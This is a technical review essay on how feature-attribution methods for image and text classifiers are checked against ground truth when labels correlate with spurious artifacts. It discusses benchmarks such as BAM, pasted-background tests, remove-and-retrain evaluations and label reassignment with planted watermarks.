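# Ground truth for feature attribution when labels correlate with spurious artifacts

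## What attribution methods claim and why they are hard to check

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, mattered to a machine-learning model's output. People often use them to check whether a model has learned to rely on the wrong features. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) give the example of a neural network that detects cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. A larger share of its patients have cancer, so the timestamp correlates with the diagnosis. The network may learn to rely on tumours, the timestamp, or both, and its accuracy on more images from the same two hospitals does not show which.

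The network in this example is a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from inputs already marked with the correct class, called the label (here "cancer" or "no cancer"). The timestamp is an artifact, a feature of the data that correlates with the label but has no meaningful connection to the task. A developer who already suspected the timestamp could test it without attribution by running the same X-ray through the classifier with and without the stamp and comparing the outputs. But nobody can list every artifact in a large dataset in advance, so developers compute an attribution map and check whether the high scores fall on anything that looks out of place. This works only if the map does not miss features that the classifier relies on.

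*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a text classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The paper's attribution method gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

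### How six methods make a map

The simplest of the common methods is the gradient map, described in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, so the method approximates the network near one image with a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. The map shows the size of each derivative, which is how strongly the score would respond to a very small change in that pixel.

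Gradient maps look noisy, so Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to many copies of the image and average the copies' gradient maps. They reason that the derivatives fluctuate over changes too small for a person to see, so a local average should be more meaningful than the value at one point.

Gradients have another weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 its value rises from 0 to 1, yet at x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient gives x no credit. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ (often a black image), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

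IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the network's output on the real input and on the baseline.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds its map from the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids, each measuring the response to some visual pattern at each location. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid's values, adds the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero. The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes) and shows only evidence in favour of the class.

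LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a small linear model to these results, giving more weight to the altered images closest to the original. Each patch's coefficient in the linear model is its score.

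*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. Most classifiers cannot accept an input with missing features, so practical versions replace them with values from other data and approximate the full average.

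These definitions can disagree even on a fully known function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole line from the baseline to the input. Shapley averaging gives each number half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right, so a test that requires exact scores favors one definition over another. Zhou and colleagues rely on a weaker requirement, that an explanation should not highlight features the model ignores completely. LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, but either would be giving a bad explanation if it did this.

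### What "the right region" can mean

Checking an attribution map requires deciding where the scores should fall. A radiologist looking at the X-ray would point to the tumour. A statistician who measured which features correlate with the label across the dataset would mark both the tumour and the timestamp. If the classifier uses only the timestamp, the correct map of its behaviour highlights only the top-left corner, where the timestamp appears.

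A data-based ground truth states which features carry information about the label in the data, while a model-based ground truth states which features influence a given model's output. In the newsgroup case, the 99% figure describes the data, and LIME's high score for "Posting" estimates the word's influence on the model. Researchers obtain the two kinds of ground truth in different ways. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) divides ground-truth evaluations into those based on synthetic data and those based on a model simple enough to interpret directly.

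Researchers disagree about whether the ground truth for an explanation should come from the model or the data. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) argue that an explanation should describe how the model reaches its prediction, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual purposes of explanation, such as correcting a dataset or making a scientific discovery, require knowledge about the data. They argue that popular methods cannot supply this knowledge because they also assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no association with the label but help a model cancel noise in other features. Finding out whether a cancer classifier uses timestamps requires ground truth about the model.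 But experimenters can control the data much more easily than what a network learns from it, so they often have to infer the model's behavior from the data.

Researchers call a region or cue "legitimate" if it can account for the model's accuracy, whether or not it is medically proper. If the timestamp separates the two classes, it is a legitimate basis for the classifier's decisions in this sense, and a map that highlights it may well be correct.

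### Agreement with people

The most natural way to check an attribution map is to see whether it highlights what a person would highlight. This check confuses two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at the map, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human annotations of the "right" words or pixels have the same defect, because they record what the model should have used rather than what it did use.

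Measuring whether people make better decisions with an explanation does not test whether it reflects how the model made its decision, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would perform better, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's decision.

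Image methods have the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf. A test that measures how much attribution falls inside a box around the butterfly would lower the method's score for this, even though the network may have used the leaf. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the noise in gradient maps was a defect or an accurate reflection of how networks classify. Without ground truth, they compared maps by eye, so their evidence shows that SmoothGrad maps are easier to read, but not whether they are more accurate.

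### Deleting features

Other checks don't rely on human judgment. The tester deletes the pixels with the highest attribution scores, for instance by painting them grey, and measures how far the class score falls, which should be steeply if the map is good.

Zhou and colleagues point out that testing features by deleting them one after another can mislead even for a simple OR of two active inputs. Suppose an X-ray classifier outputs 1 ("cancer") if it finds a tumour or a timestamp, and an image contains both, so f(tumour, stamp) = f(1, 1) = 1. If the stamp is deleted first, the output remains f(1, 0) = 1, and the stamp appears irrelevant. Deleting the tumour next lowers the output to f(0, 0) = 0, so the tumour gets all the credit. Reversing the order reverses the result, although the function treats both inputs identically. A developer who trusted the first result would conclude that the timestamp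 had no effect, even though a timestamp alone is enough to produce a cancer diagnosis in a healthy patient.

Deleting pixels also creates images unlike any the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, and those reached 63.53%. Most of the drop must therefore have come from the images being unfamiliar to the original network rather than from the loss of information.

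Deletion tests do not track the ground truth well where it is known. *AttributionLab* (2023) ranked eight attribution methods on a synthetic task with designed ground-truth masks. Integrated Gradients came first in both the deletion test and the insertion test, which reveals pixels in order of score instead of removing them, but seventh when compared with the ground truth. The reported rank correlations with the ground-truth order are 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion (1 is perfect agreement), but the ranks printed alongside them imply negative values. The comparison covers only one task and eight methods, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

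### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues responded by adding retraining to the test, which they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester deletes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and records how much accuracy drops. By this measure, the basic methods they tried, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random.

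The retrained network, however, may rely on different features from the original. Suppose the original classifier uses only feature x₁, while another feature, x₂, predicts the label equally well. The correct map highlights x₁. When the tester removes x₁ and retrains, the new network uses x₂ and is just as accurate, so the test rejects a correct map, as Zhou and colleagues observe. Hooker and colleagues had acknowledged that accuracy might not fall until all the redundant features are gone, and they deleted pixels at several levels, up to 90%, to look for a sudden drop. This helps if the map also ranks x₂ highly, but a faithful map need not do so when the model ignores x₂.

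*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) traces ROAR's odd results to this gap between what a model has learned and what the data contain. It adds a new cause, the sign of the scores. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with large negative scores survive. These pixels are often informative. A feature that two classes share can count against one class because it is stronger evidence for the other, and a retrained network can learn to use it. The paper's remedy reverses the test by keeping the top-scoring pixels, deleting the rest and retraining, so that a good map preserves accuracy.

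With 90% of the pixels deleted, this version ranked Integrated Gradients above SmoothGrad and plain gradients on all three of their small datasets. Under ROAR, its rank among the three had ranged from best to worst depending on the dataset. The reversed test is clearly more stable. It is harder to say whether it is more correct, because Cai and colleagues judge it partly by whether it reproduces the order that theory led them to expect. In a version that saves compute by retraining only the network's final layer, Integrated Gradients was barely distinguishable from random on SwinT, a large transformer. They interpret this as a failure of Integrated Gradients and offer plausible mechanisms, but without a known answer it is difficult to rule out a fault in the test.

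### Bias from masking

Masking can also distort an attribution map while it is being computed, because LIME and SHAP both depend on the classifier's output for incomplete inputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. Across many scans, the errors tend towards "healthy". A method that scores a patch by how the output changes when the patch is removed will then attribute the diagnosis to harmless tissue.

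The correction leaves the network unchanged and learns a linear adjustment to its output scores, so that predictions on masked images match those on intact ones. On the brain scans, it improved LIME and SHAP maps by a measure of whether the top-ranked features alone can sustain the prediction. The correction addresses a real problem and takes little computation, but this result isn't an independent check, because the measure itself relies on masking and the new maps describe the adjusted classifier.

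### Planting the artifact

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the side effects of altering the data from the faults of the model and those of the attribution method. They turned to axioms instead, such as the rule that a feature must score zero if the function does not depend on it. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sanity checks but object that they do not define a correct explanation.

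An experimenter can instead build a case with a known answer, for example by taking X-rays without timestamps, adding a stamp to those labelled "cancer", training a classifier on them, and checking whether the attribution map highlights the stamp. However, the classifier may still rely on tumours and ignore the stamp, however well the stamp predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues therefore first reassign the labels at random, so that the anatomy no longer predicts them, and then add the stamps. A classifier that still does much better than chance on a large test set must be using the stamp's presence or absence. If its map assigns the scores to the lungs, the attribution method is at fault, not the classifier.

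## Objects pasted onto backgrounds: two early benchmarks

Two research groups planted known features in photographs before Zhou and colleagues did, but neither reassigned the labels. Yang and Kim (2019), in *BIM*, pasted objects onto scenes and trained networks to recognise either the object or the scene. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. Both experiments depend on whether the researchers knew which part of the picture their networks used.

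### Ten objects on ten scenes

Yang and Kim later renamed their benchmark BAM. They cut objects such as dogs out of photographs in MSCOCO, a collection in which people have outlined each object. They then rescaled the objects to between a third and a half of the scene and pasted them at random positions onto photographs of bedrooms, bamboo forests and other places. From ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, they made 100,000 images and used 90% of them for training. Each image has one label for its object and another for its scene. On the same images, they trained one network to predict the object and another to predict the scene.

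Each object appears equally often in every scene, so objects and scenes carry no information about each other's labels. To check that neither network relied on the part of the image irrelevant to its label, Yang and Kim removed that part. The scene network classified 94.0% of the test images correctly, and 93.6% when the scenes had no object in them. The object network's accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.1% when plain grey replaced the scene.

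They also did the reverse and kept only the part to be ignored. Both networks' accuracy fell to just under 10%, the level of guessing. This result adds little. A dog on a grey background carries no information about the missing scene, so no classifier could name the scene more than about one time in ten, whatever it had learned.

### Why BAM claims only relative importance

Yang and Kim claim only that the dog matters more to one network than to another, or that one part of an image matters more than what it replaced, and they check whether the attribution changes in the same direction. They decided against relying on whether a method gives the dog a score near zero if the dog is irrelevant to the scene network. A useless method that scores every pixel zero would pass that test, and methods work on different scales, so a score of 0.3 might mark an important feature in one and an unimportant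 feature in another.

All the scores start from the average attribution inside the region R that the object covers:

g(f, x) = (1/|R|) × Σ eᵢ(f, x), summed over the pixels i in R

Here eᵢ(f, x) is the score the method gives pixel i when it explains network f on image x. The benchmark counts only positive scores because it tests whether a method wrongly marks features as important.

The model contrast score is the average of g for the object network minus its average for the scene network, over images that both networks classify correctly. The dog is decisive for the object network and irrelevant for the scene network, so a higher contrast is better. Subtraction only partly solves the problem of scale. A method that produces a few scattered bright pixels has a low average inside any region, so its contrast will be small even if all those pixels move onto the dog.

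For the input dependence rate, the network stays the same and the image changes. The tester compares the scene network's attribution in R when the dog is there with its attribution in R when the original scene is visible. The rate is the percentage of image pairs in which the dog gets less attribution than the scenery it covers, and random regions give about 50%. The expectation that the dog should score lower does not always hold. If the dog covers a piece of ceiling that the network never used to recognise a bedroom, neither matters to the network, and there is no right answer about which should score lower.

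The input independence rate uses a patch that an optimiser designs for the purpose. Starting from a picture of a dog, the optimiser looks for a patch δ that minimises

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − η‖δ‖² + penalties

The first term keeps the network's output almost unchanged, and the second rewards a strong patch so that δ does not vanish. The penalties keep the pixel values valid and the changes inside R. The resulting dog is clearly visible but hardly affects the output. The rate is the percentage of images in which adding this dog changes the attribution in R by less than 10%, a threshold that Yang and Kim chose by eye.

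### The rankings

TCAV had the highest model contrast. It scores how much a whole concept, such as "dog", matters to a class, and does not produce maps. Grad-CAM was a close second, followed by SmoothGrad. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that passes only positive signals back through the network, barely distinguished between the networks. The dog's edges stayed visible in its maps whether or not the dog mattered.

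Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on both input dependence and input independence. On input independence, most of the other methods gave much more attribution to the optimised dog in over 80% of the images. The plain gradient did poorly on model contrast, however. Yang and Kim conclude that users should choose a method according to the mistake they most want to avoid.

They call the 80% figure alarming. One of their explanations is convincing. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so a conspicuous patch can raise its scores directly. But an unchanged output does not prove that the patch doesn't affect the network's computation. The optimiser can produce a dog whose parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel, or one that replaces the evidence it disturbs with an equal amount of its own. A method that highlights such a patch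 may be describing the network correctly.

The contrast between the object network and the scene network is more reliable because, in the balanced dataset, only the object can help predict the object label and only the scene can help predict the scene label. Yang and Kim expect a method that fails this easy test to fail harder ones too, but they do not promise that a method that passes will be right about natural photographs.

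### A dog in some of the scenes

The balanced dataset makes an object either decisive or irrelevant. To create intermediate degrees of importance, Yang and Kim trained ten more scene networks and varied k, the fraction of the ten scene classes that had a dog pasted in. At k = 0.1, the dog appears only in bamboo forests and the other nine classes contain no pasted object, according to the PyPI page for *BIM*, which hosts the benchmark's code. At k = 1.0, every class has a dog. As k rises, the dog becomes less useful for identifying the scene, so its importance to the network should fall.

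They measured this importance by testing each network on bamboo forests with and without the dog. Removing the dog lowered accuracy from 97% to 78% at k = 0.1, but only from 95% to 93% at k = 1.0. The loss was 14 to 21 percentage points at every value of k up to 0.6 and close to zero from 0.7 onwards.

Yang and Kim then correlated each method's contrast score, computed against the k = 1.0 network, with these measured losses. The losses are a better yardstick than k, which describes the data rather than the network. TCAV had the highest correlation and Grad-CAM nearly matched it, while the other methods' scores changed much less. Because the losses fall into two clusters, a high correlation mainly shows that a method can distinguish networks that rely on the dog from those that don't, and is weak evidence that the method tracks finer degrees of importance.

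### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution methods help people debug a model. They built networks with known defects, computed attribution maps for them with 15 methods, and ran a user study on some of the maps. One defect was a background that gives away the label. They took about 5,000 photographs each of dogs and birds, cut the animals out, and pasted all the birds onto a sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. A small convolutional network learned to tell the two classes apart.

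To confirm that the network had learned the shortcut, they tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. It was right 97% of the time, the same as with the animals in place. They concluded that the network was using the background, and compared the attribution maps with two masks showing where the attribution scores should fall.

The background mask gives full importance to every background pixel and none to the animal. The weighted mask is the background mask multiplied by the map that the same attribution method produces for the background without the animal. If a method highlights a few bamboo stems in the empty forest, then under the weighted mask it should highlight the same stems, and not the dog, when the dog is there.

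They measured the match with the structural similarity index, SSIM, which engineers developed to judge how alike two pictures look. It compares small windows a and b from the same place in both pictures:

SSIM(a, b) = [(2μₐμᵦ + c₁)(2σₐᵦ + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μᵦ² + c₁)(σₐ² + σᵦ² + c₂)]

In this formula μₐ and μᵦ are the average brightness of the windows, σₐ² and σᵦ² their variances, σₐᵦ their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1. Some of the results, which are averages over 190 images, were:

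| Method | Match with background mask | Match with weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |

SmoothGrad-Squared squares each score in a SmoothGrad map. VarGrad takes the variance of SmoothGrad's noisy gradient maps instead of their average. These two are by far the worst of the 15 methods when scored against the background mask and the best two when scored against the weighted mask.

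### Why the masks disagree

The background mask is uniformly bright, and SSIM gives darker maps lower scores. If a map has the value 0.3 throughout a window where the mask has the value 1, the brightness part of the score is 2 × 0.3 / (0.3² + 1), or 0.55, leaving out the small constants. Squaring the map turns 0.3 into 0.09 and lowers this part of the score to 0.18. Squaring does not change which pixels have the largest absolute scores, so SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared rank the same pixels highest. The tenfold difference between their SSIM scores, 0.63 against 0.063, probably reflects brightness more than where the methods locate the evidence.

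A uniform mask also may not accurately describe a network that relies on the background. The network might recognise a sky from a patch of blue in one corner, and a correct map could then leave most of the sky dark.

The weighted mask avoids this by letting each method decide which parts of the background count, but then the method's own mistakes become part of the correct answer. A method that ignored the network and traced the edges in the picture would trace the same bamboo with and without the dog, so it would match the weighted mask everywhere except on the dog. Guided Backpropagation comes close to this case. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps hardly change when random weights replace those in a network's upper layers, so they miss much of what the network has learned. Guided Backpropagation still scored 0.82 against the weighted mask, almost the same as the plain gradient.

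Adebayo and colleagues took the scores of 0.78 to 0.98 on the weighted mask as evidence that the methods identify the background, and reported similar evidence from the background mask. They compared these scores with that of random noise, 0.000003, which is a very low baseline. Another experiment in the same paper provides a higher one. The researchers applied the methods to pictures of clothing using two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The two networks' gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70, although their pixel rankings were essentially unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.001). No method scored above 0.70 against the background mask. One reviewer remarked in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) that measures such as SSIM "seem ad-hoc", and the objection looks justified.

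### The outline of the missing animal

Even an attribution map that matches the background mask perfectly doesn't show that the network ignores the dog. Such a map highlights the whole background and leaves a dog-shaped hole, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the network may be recognising the dog from the outline of that hole. This objection doesn't affect the 97% accuracy on backgrounds alone, because those skies and forests had no holes in them. It applies to the mask, which treats the pixels around the dog as if they contained no information about the dog.

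Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much an object's outline reveals about its class. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, removed the object in several ways, and trained and tested a network on each kind of image. Accuracy was 70.9% when they blacked out the object along its outline, 54.3% when they covered it with a black rectangle, and 50.3% when they filled the rectangle with background texture. Guessing would give 11%. The outlined version also keeps the strip of background between the object and the edge of the rectangle, which explains part of its advantage, but the 17-point gap over the black rectangle suggests that shape contributes a good deal. These networks trained on images with the object removed, so the result shows how much information the outline contains, but a network trained on intact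 images may or may not use that information.

The same leak affects the deletion tests that Hooker and colleagues tried to repair by retraining. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the label is the side of the image that an object is on. A good map marks the object, which is then deleted. The retrained network can still predict the label from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a poor score.

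Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing tells about another. Let C be the class, M the shape of the deleted region and x′ the image after the deletion. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the hole's shape is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape itself. The third offsets the second, but falls to zero when the shape is fully visible in the image, as it is when the tester fills the hole with a colour that occurs nowhere else. Their remedy, ROAD, makes the shape hard to recover by filling the hole with noisy estimates based on the neighbouring pixels.

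Later papers still take precautions against this leak. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a ROAD evaluation specifically to limit it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) describes a different precaution for planted features, in which the tester leaves no hole because the marked pixels are replaced with those from the same image before the feature was planted.

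Zhou and colleagues extend the outline objection to BAM, whose objects are also cut-outs. If the object network recognises a dog partly from the contrast along its edge, some correct attribution falls just outside the dog, where the model contrast score does not count it. The effect on the score is probably limited, because a method only has to give the dog more attribution in the object network than in the scene network.

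### When the animal and the background both suffice

A more serious objection concerns the claim that the network uses only the background. In the training images every bird has a sky behind it and every dog has bamboo. At least four simple rules classify all of them correctly:

- go by the background
- go by the animal
- answer "bird" if either the animal or the background points to a bird
- answer "bird" only if both do

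The rules give different answers only for a dog in front of a sky or a bird in front of bamboo, and the training set contains neither. Testing on empty backgrounds rules out a network that uses only the animal, but it can't distinguish a network that ignores the animal from one that can use either the animal or the background.

Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on this dataset reached high accuracy on the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, and the two together, though they give no figures. If a network can use either cue, a map that highlights both the bird and the sky may be correct, but scoring it against the background mask would count the attribution on the bird as an error.

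The background mask may still be roughly right for the original network, since sky and bamboo are easy to tell apart and adding the animals did not raise the network's accuracy above 97%. But as Zhou and colleagues also note, what looks easy to a person does not reliably predict what a network will learn. A mask that is only probably right is a poor standard for deciding that an attribution method is wrong.

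Networks trained on ordinary photographs use both the object and the background. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on unaltered images, and it correctly classified 63% of objects shown against black and 41% of backgrounds with the object removed, both far above guessing. They also tested which rule the network followed by pasting objects onto backgrounds from other images. Accuracy was 74% when the new background came from the same class as the object and 54% when it came from a random class, so the network was evidently weighing the object and the background together.

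### What BAM's accuracy losses can answer

Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to BAM's varying dogs. The scene labels stayed the same, so the network could still rely on the scene alone. Yang and Kim's measurements partly answer this objection. The network lost 19 points when the dog was removed, which should not happen if it relied on the scene alone.

At k = 0.1 the network never saw a bamboo forest without a dog during training, and Zhou and colleagues object that its 19-point loss may come from this unfamiliarity. But the network at k = 1.0 had never seen any scene without a dog, and it lost only 2 points. Unfamiliarity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 19-point loss, though the comparison doesn't rule it out, since these are different networks with different training sets.

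At k = 0.1, the network still classifies 78% of the bamboo forests correctly without the dog. The bamboo is sufficient in those images, but the dog may have contributed to the decision when it was present, so the accuracy figures do not determine how much attribution the dog deserves. They also do not show whether the network responds to the dog in bamboo forests or uses the absence of a dog as evidence for the other nine scenes. Zhou and colleagues also raise the second possibility.

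A network doesn't necessarily use a feature that correlates perfectly with the label. In the bird experiment, the sky and the bird both predict "bird" perfectly, so the network could use either or both. To show that a network uses a particular feature, the experimenter has to make the alternatives uninformative. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with randomly chosen backgrounds, its accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to about 15%, close to guessing. In BAM's balanced dataset, the scene likewise carries no information about the object label, so an object network with 91.1% accuracy must be using the object or its outline.

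## Watermarked birds: defining the region a model can be using

Yang and Kim assembled every BAM image themselves, so they could make the scene useless for predicting the object. An ordinary photograph already contains the content that identifies its class, and cutting that content out would leave a hole. Zhou and colleagues therefore leave it in place and reassign the labels before they add the artifact.

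They picked pairs of bird species that a standard image network, ResNet-34, often confuses, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr, using 1,000 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. A network trained on the unaltered pictures mistook 33 of the 100 Forster's terns in the test set for common terns. If a network trained on such a pair gets nearly every test image right, something other than the birds is probably responsible.

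### Reassigning the labels

Each photograph keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the label of the other species. The flip is random and has nothing to do with what the photograph shows. Suppose a classifier sees only the original photographs and agrees with the original labels on a fraction a of them. Where it agrees, it matches the new label with probability r, and where it disagrees, with probability 1 − r. Its expected accuracy on the new labels is therefore

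a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

This is a weighted average of r and 1 − r, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two:

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.9, a perfect bird expert averages 90%, and an expert who identifies 80% of the birds correctly averages 74%. At r = 0.5, both average 50%. Below 0.5, the bound rises again because a classifier can score higher by always naming the wrong species.

For K classes, a matrix R gives the probability R_ij that an image of class i receives the new label j. Even a classifier that knows the original class can do no better than answer with the most likely new label for that class, so its expected accuracy is at most

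p* = max R_ij, taken over all i and j

This bound is safe but can be loose. Suppose there are three equally common classes, where images of one class keep their label 80% of the time and images of the other two get one of the three labels at random. The largest entry in R is 0.8, but the best accuracy achievable from the original content alone is (0.8 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3, or about 49%. A network with 70% accuracy must therefore be using something else, even though its accuracy is below p*. Zhou and colleagues use two classes in all their experiments, which avoids the problem.

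### Planting the artifact

The next step is to alter each image according to its new label. An artifact that followed the old label would be no more useful than the bird for predicting the new one. The possible manipulations are m₁, …, m_L, and q(mₗ, x) is the result of applying mₗ to image x. One manipulation may be blank, which leaves the image unchanged. In the main image experiments, images with the positive label get an artifact and those with the negative label get the blank manipulation.

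The effective region of a manipulation is the set of pixels that it changes in a given image:

φₗ(x) = { i : [q(mₗ, x)]ᵢ ≠ xᵢ }

The joint effective region is the union of these sets over all the manipulations in the experiment, including those that this image did not receive:

φ∪(x) = φ₁(x) ∪ φ₂(x) ∪ … ∪ φ_L(x)

Zhou and colleagues use five kinds of artifact. One blurs everything outside a circle, and another darkens the inside of a circle. A third shifts the colours of a vertical stripe, and a fourth replaces some of the pixels in a vertical stripe with random ones. The fifth is a watermark, the letters "IMG" followed by four random digits, placed at random inside a fixed rectangle.

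For the artifacts with a random element, they draw the region around every pixel that could have changed. The noise replaces between 2% and 10% of the pixels in its stripe, but the region is the whole stripe, and the watermark's region is the whole rectangle. These regions are wider than the ones the formula gives if it is read as describing a single random draw, and the wider regions are better. If the white letters fall on white sky, for example, some of their pixels keep their old values. The formula leaves those pixels out, even though they may be part of what the network recognises as "IMG".

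### Why high accuracy shows that the network uses the region

Suppose a network's output does not depend on any pixel in the joint effective region. The altered image is identical to the original photograph outside that region, whichever manipulation was applied, so the network produces the same output for both. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most p*. A network with an expected accuracy above p* must depend on at least one pixel inside the region.

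The argument fails if the region contains only the manipulation that the image received. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, covering only the watermark leaves a hole at the top or the bottom, and the position of the hole reveals the label. This is the same leak as with the dog-shaped hole in the background. The joint region covers both edges in every image, so its shape does not reveal the label.

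Accuracy is an average over many images, whereas an attribution map explains one. The argument extends to single images if there are two manipulations, one for each label. Imagine both versions of every test photograph, and let d be the fraction of photographs for which the network labels both versions correctly. For the rest, it either gives both versions the same answer, which is right with probability at most p*, or gets both wrong. Its expected accuracy p is therefore at most d + (1 − d)p*, which gives

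d ≥ (p − p*) / (1 − p*)

At r = 0.5, a network with 95% expected accuracy must label both versions of at least 90% of the photographs correctly. For each of these photographs, swapping one version for the other reverses the network's decision, so the decision depends on the region.

None of this helps if the artifact is too unreliable for any network's accuracy to exceed p*. The watermark in *Feature salience* (2026), for example, appears on 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures. That study keeps the true labels, but suppose an experimenter used the same watermark after reassigning labels with r = 0.8. When the animal and the watermark point to the same label, that label is right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the two labels are equally likely. The best possible accuracy is therefore 80%, exactly p*, so no network's accuracy could show that it uses the watermark. Zhou and colleagues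 describe a suitable manipulation as one that makes the label of the most predictable input more certain than p*. That condition is too weak, because this watermark meets it. A watermark that appears on every positive image and no negative image would allow accuracy above p*.

### Ruling out luck

The bound applies to expected accuracy, and on a finite test set a network that ignores the artifact may get lucky. With N test images, the probability that such a network reaches accuracy p or higher is at most

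Σ C(N, n) × (p*)ⁿ × (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed from n = ⌊pN⌋ to N

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n images from N. A pair of bird species has 200 test images, so 95% accuracy means at least 190 correct answers. The last column of the table gives the lower bound on d, treating 95% as the expected accuracy.

| r | Probability of 190 or more correct without using the artifact | Least share of photographs whose decision depends on the region |
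|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 90% |
| 0.8 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 50% |
| 1.0 | no useful limit | none |

At r = 0.5, a network could not pass by luck. At r = 0.9, about one network in 120 could. Zhou and colleagues trained 20 networks at this setting, so the chance of at least one passing by luck was about 15%. But all 20 exceeded 95%, which luck cannot plausibly explain.

The check works only on images the network did not train on, because a large network can memorise random labels and reach 100% accuracy on its training images without using the artifact.

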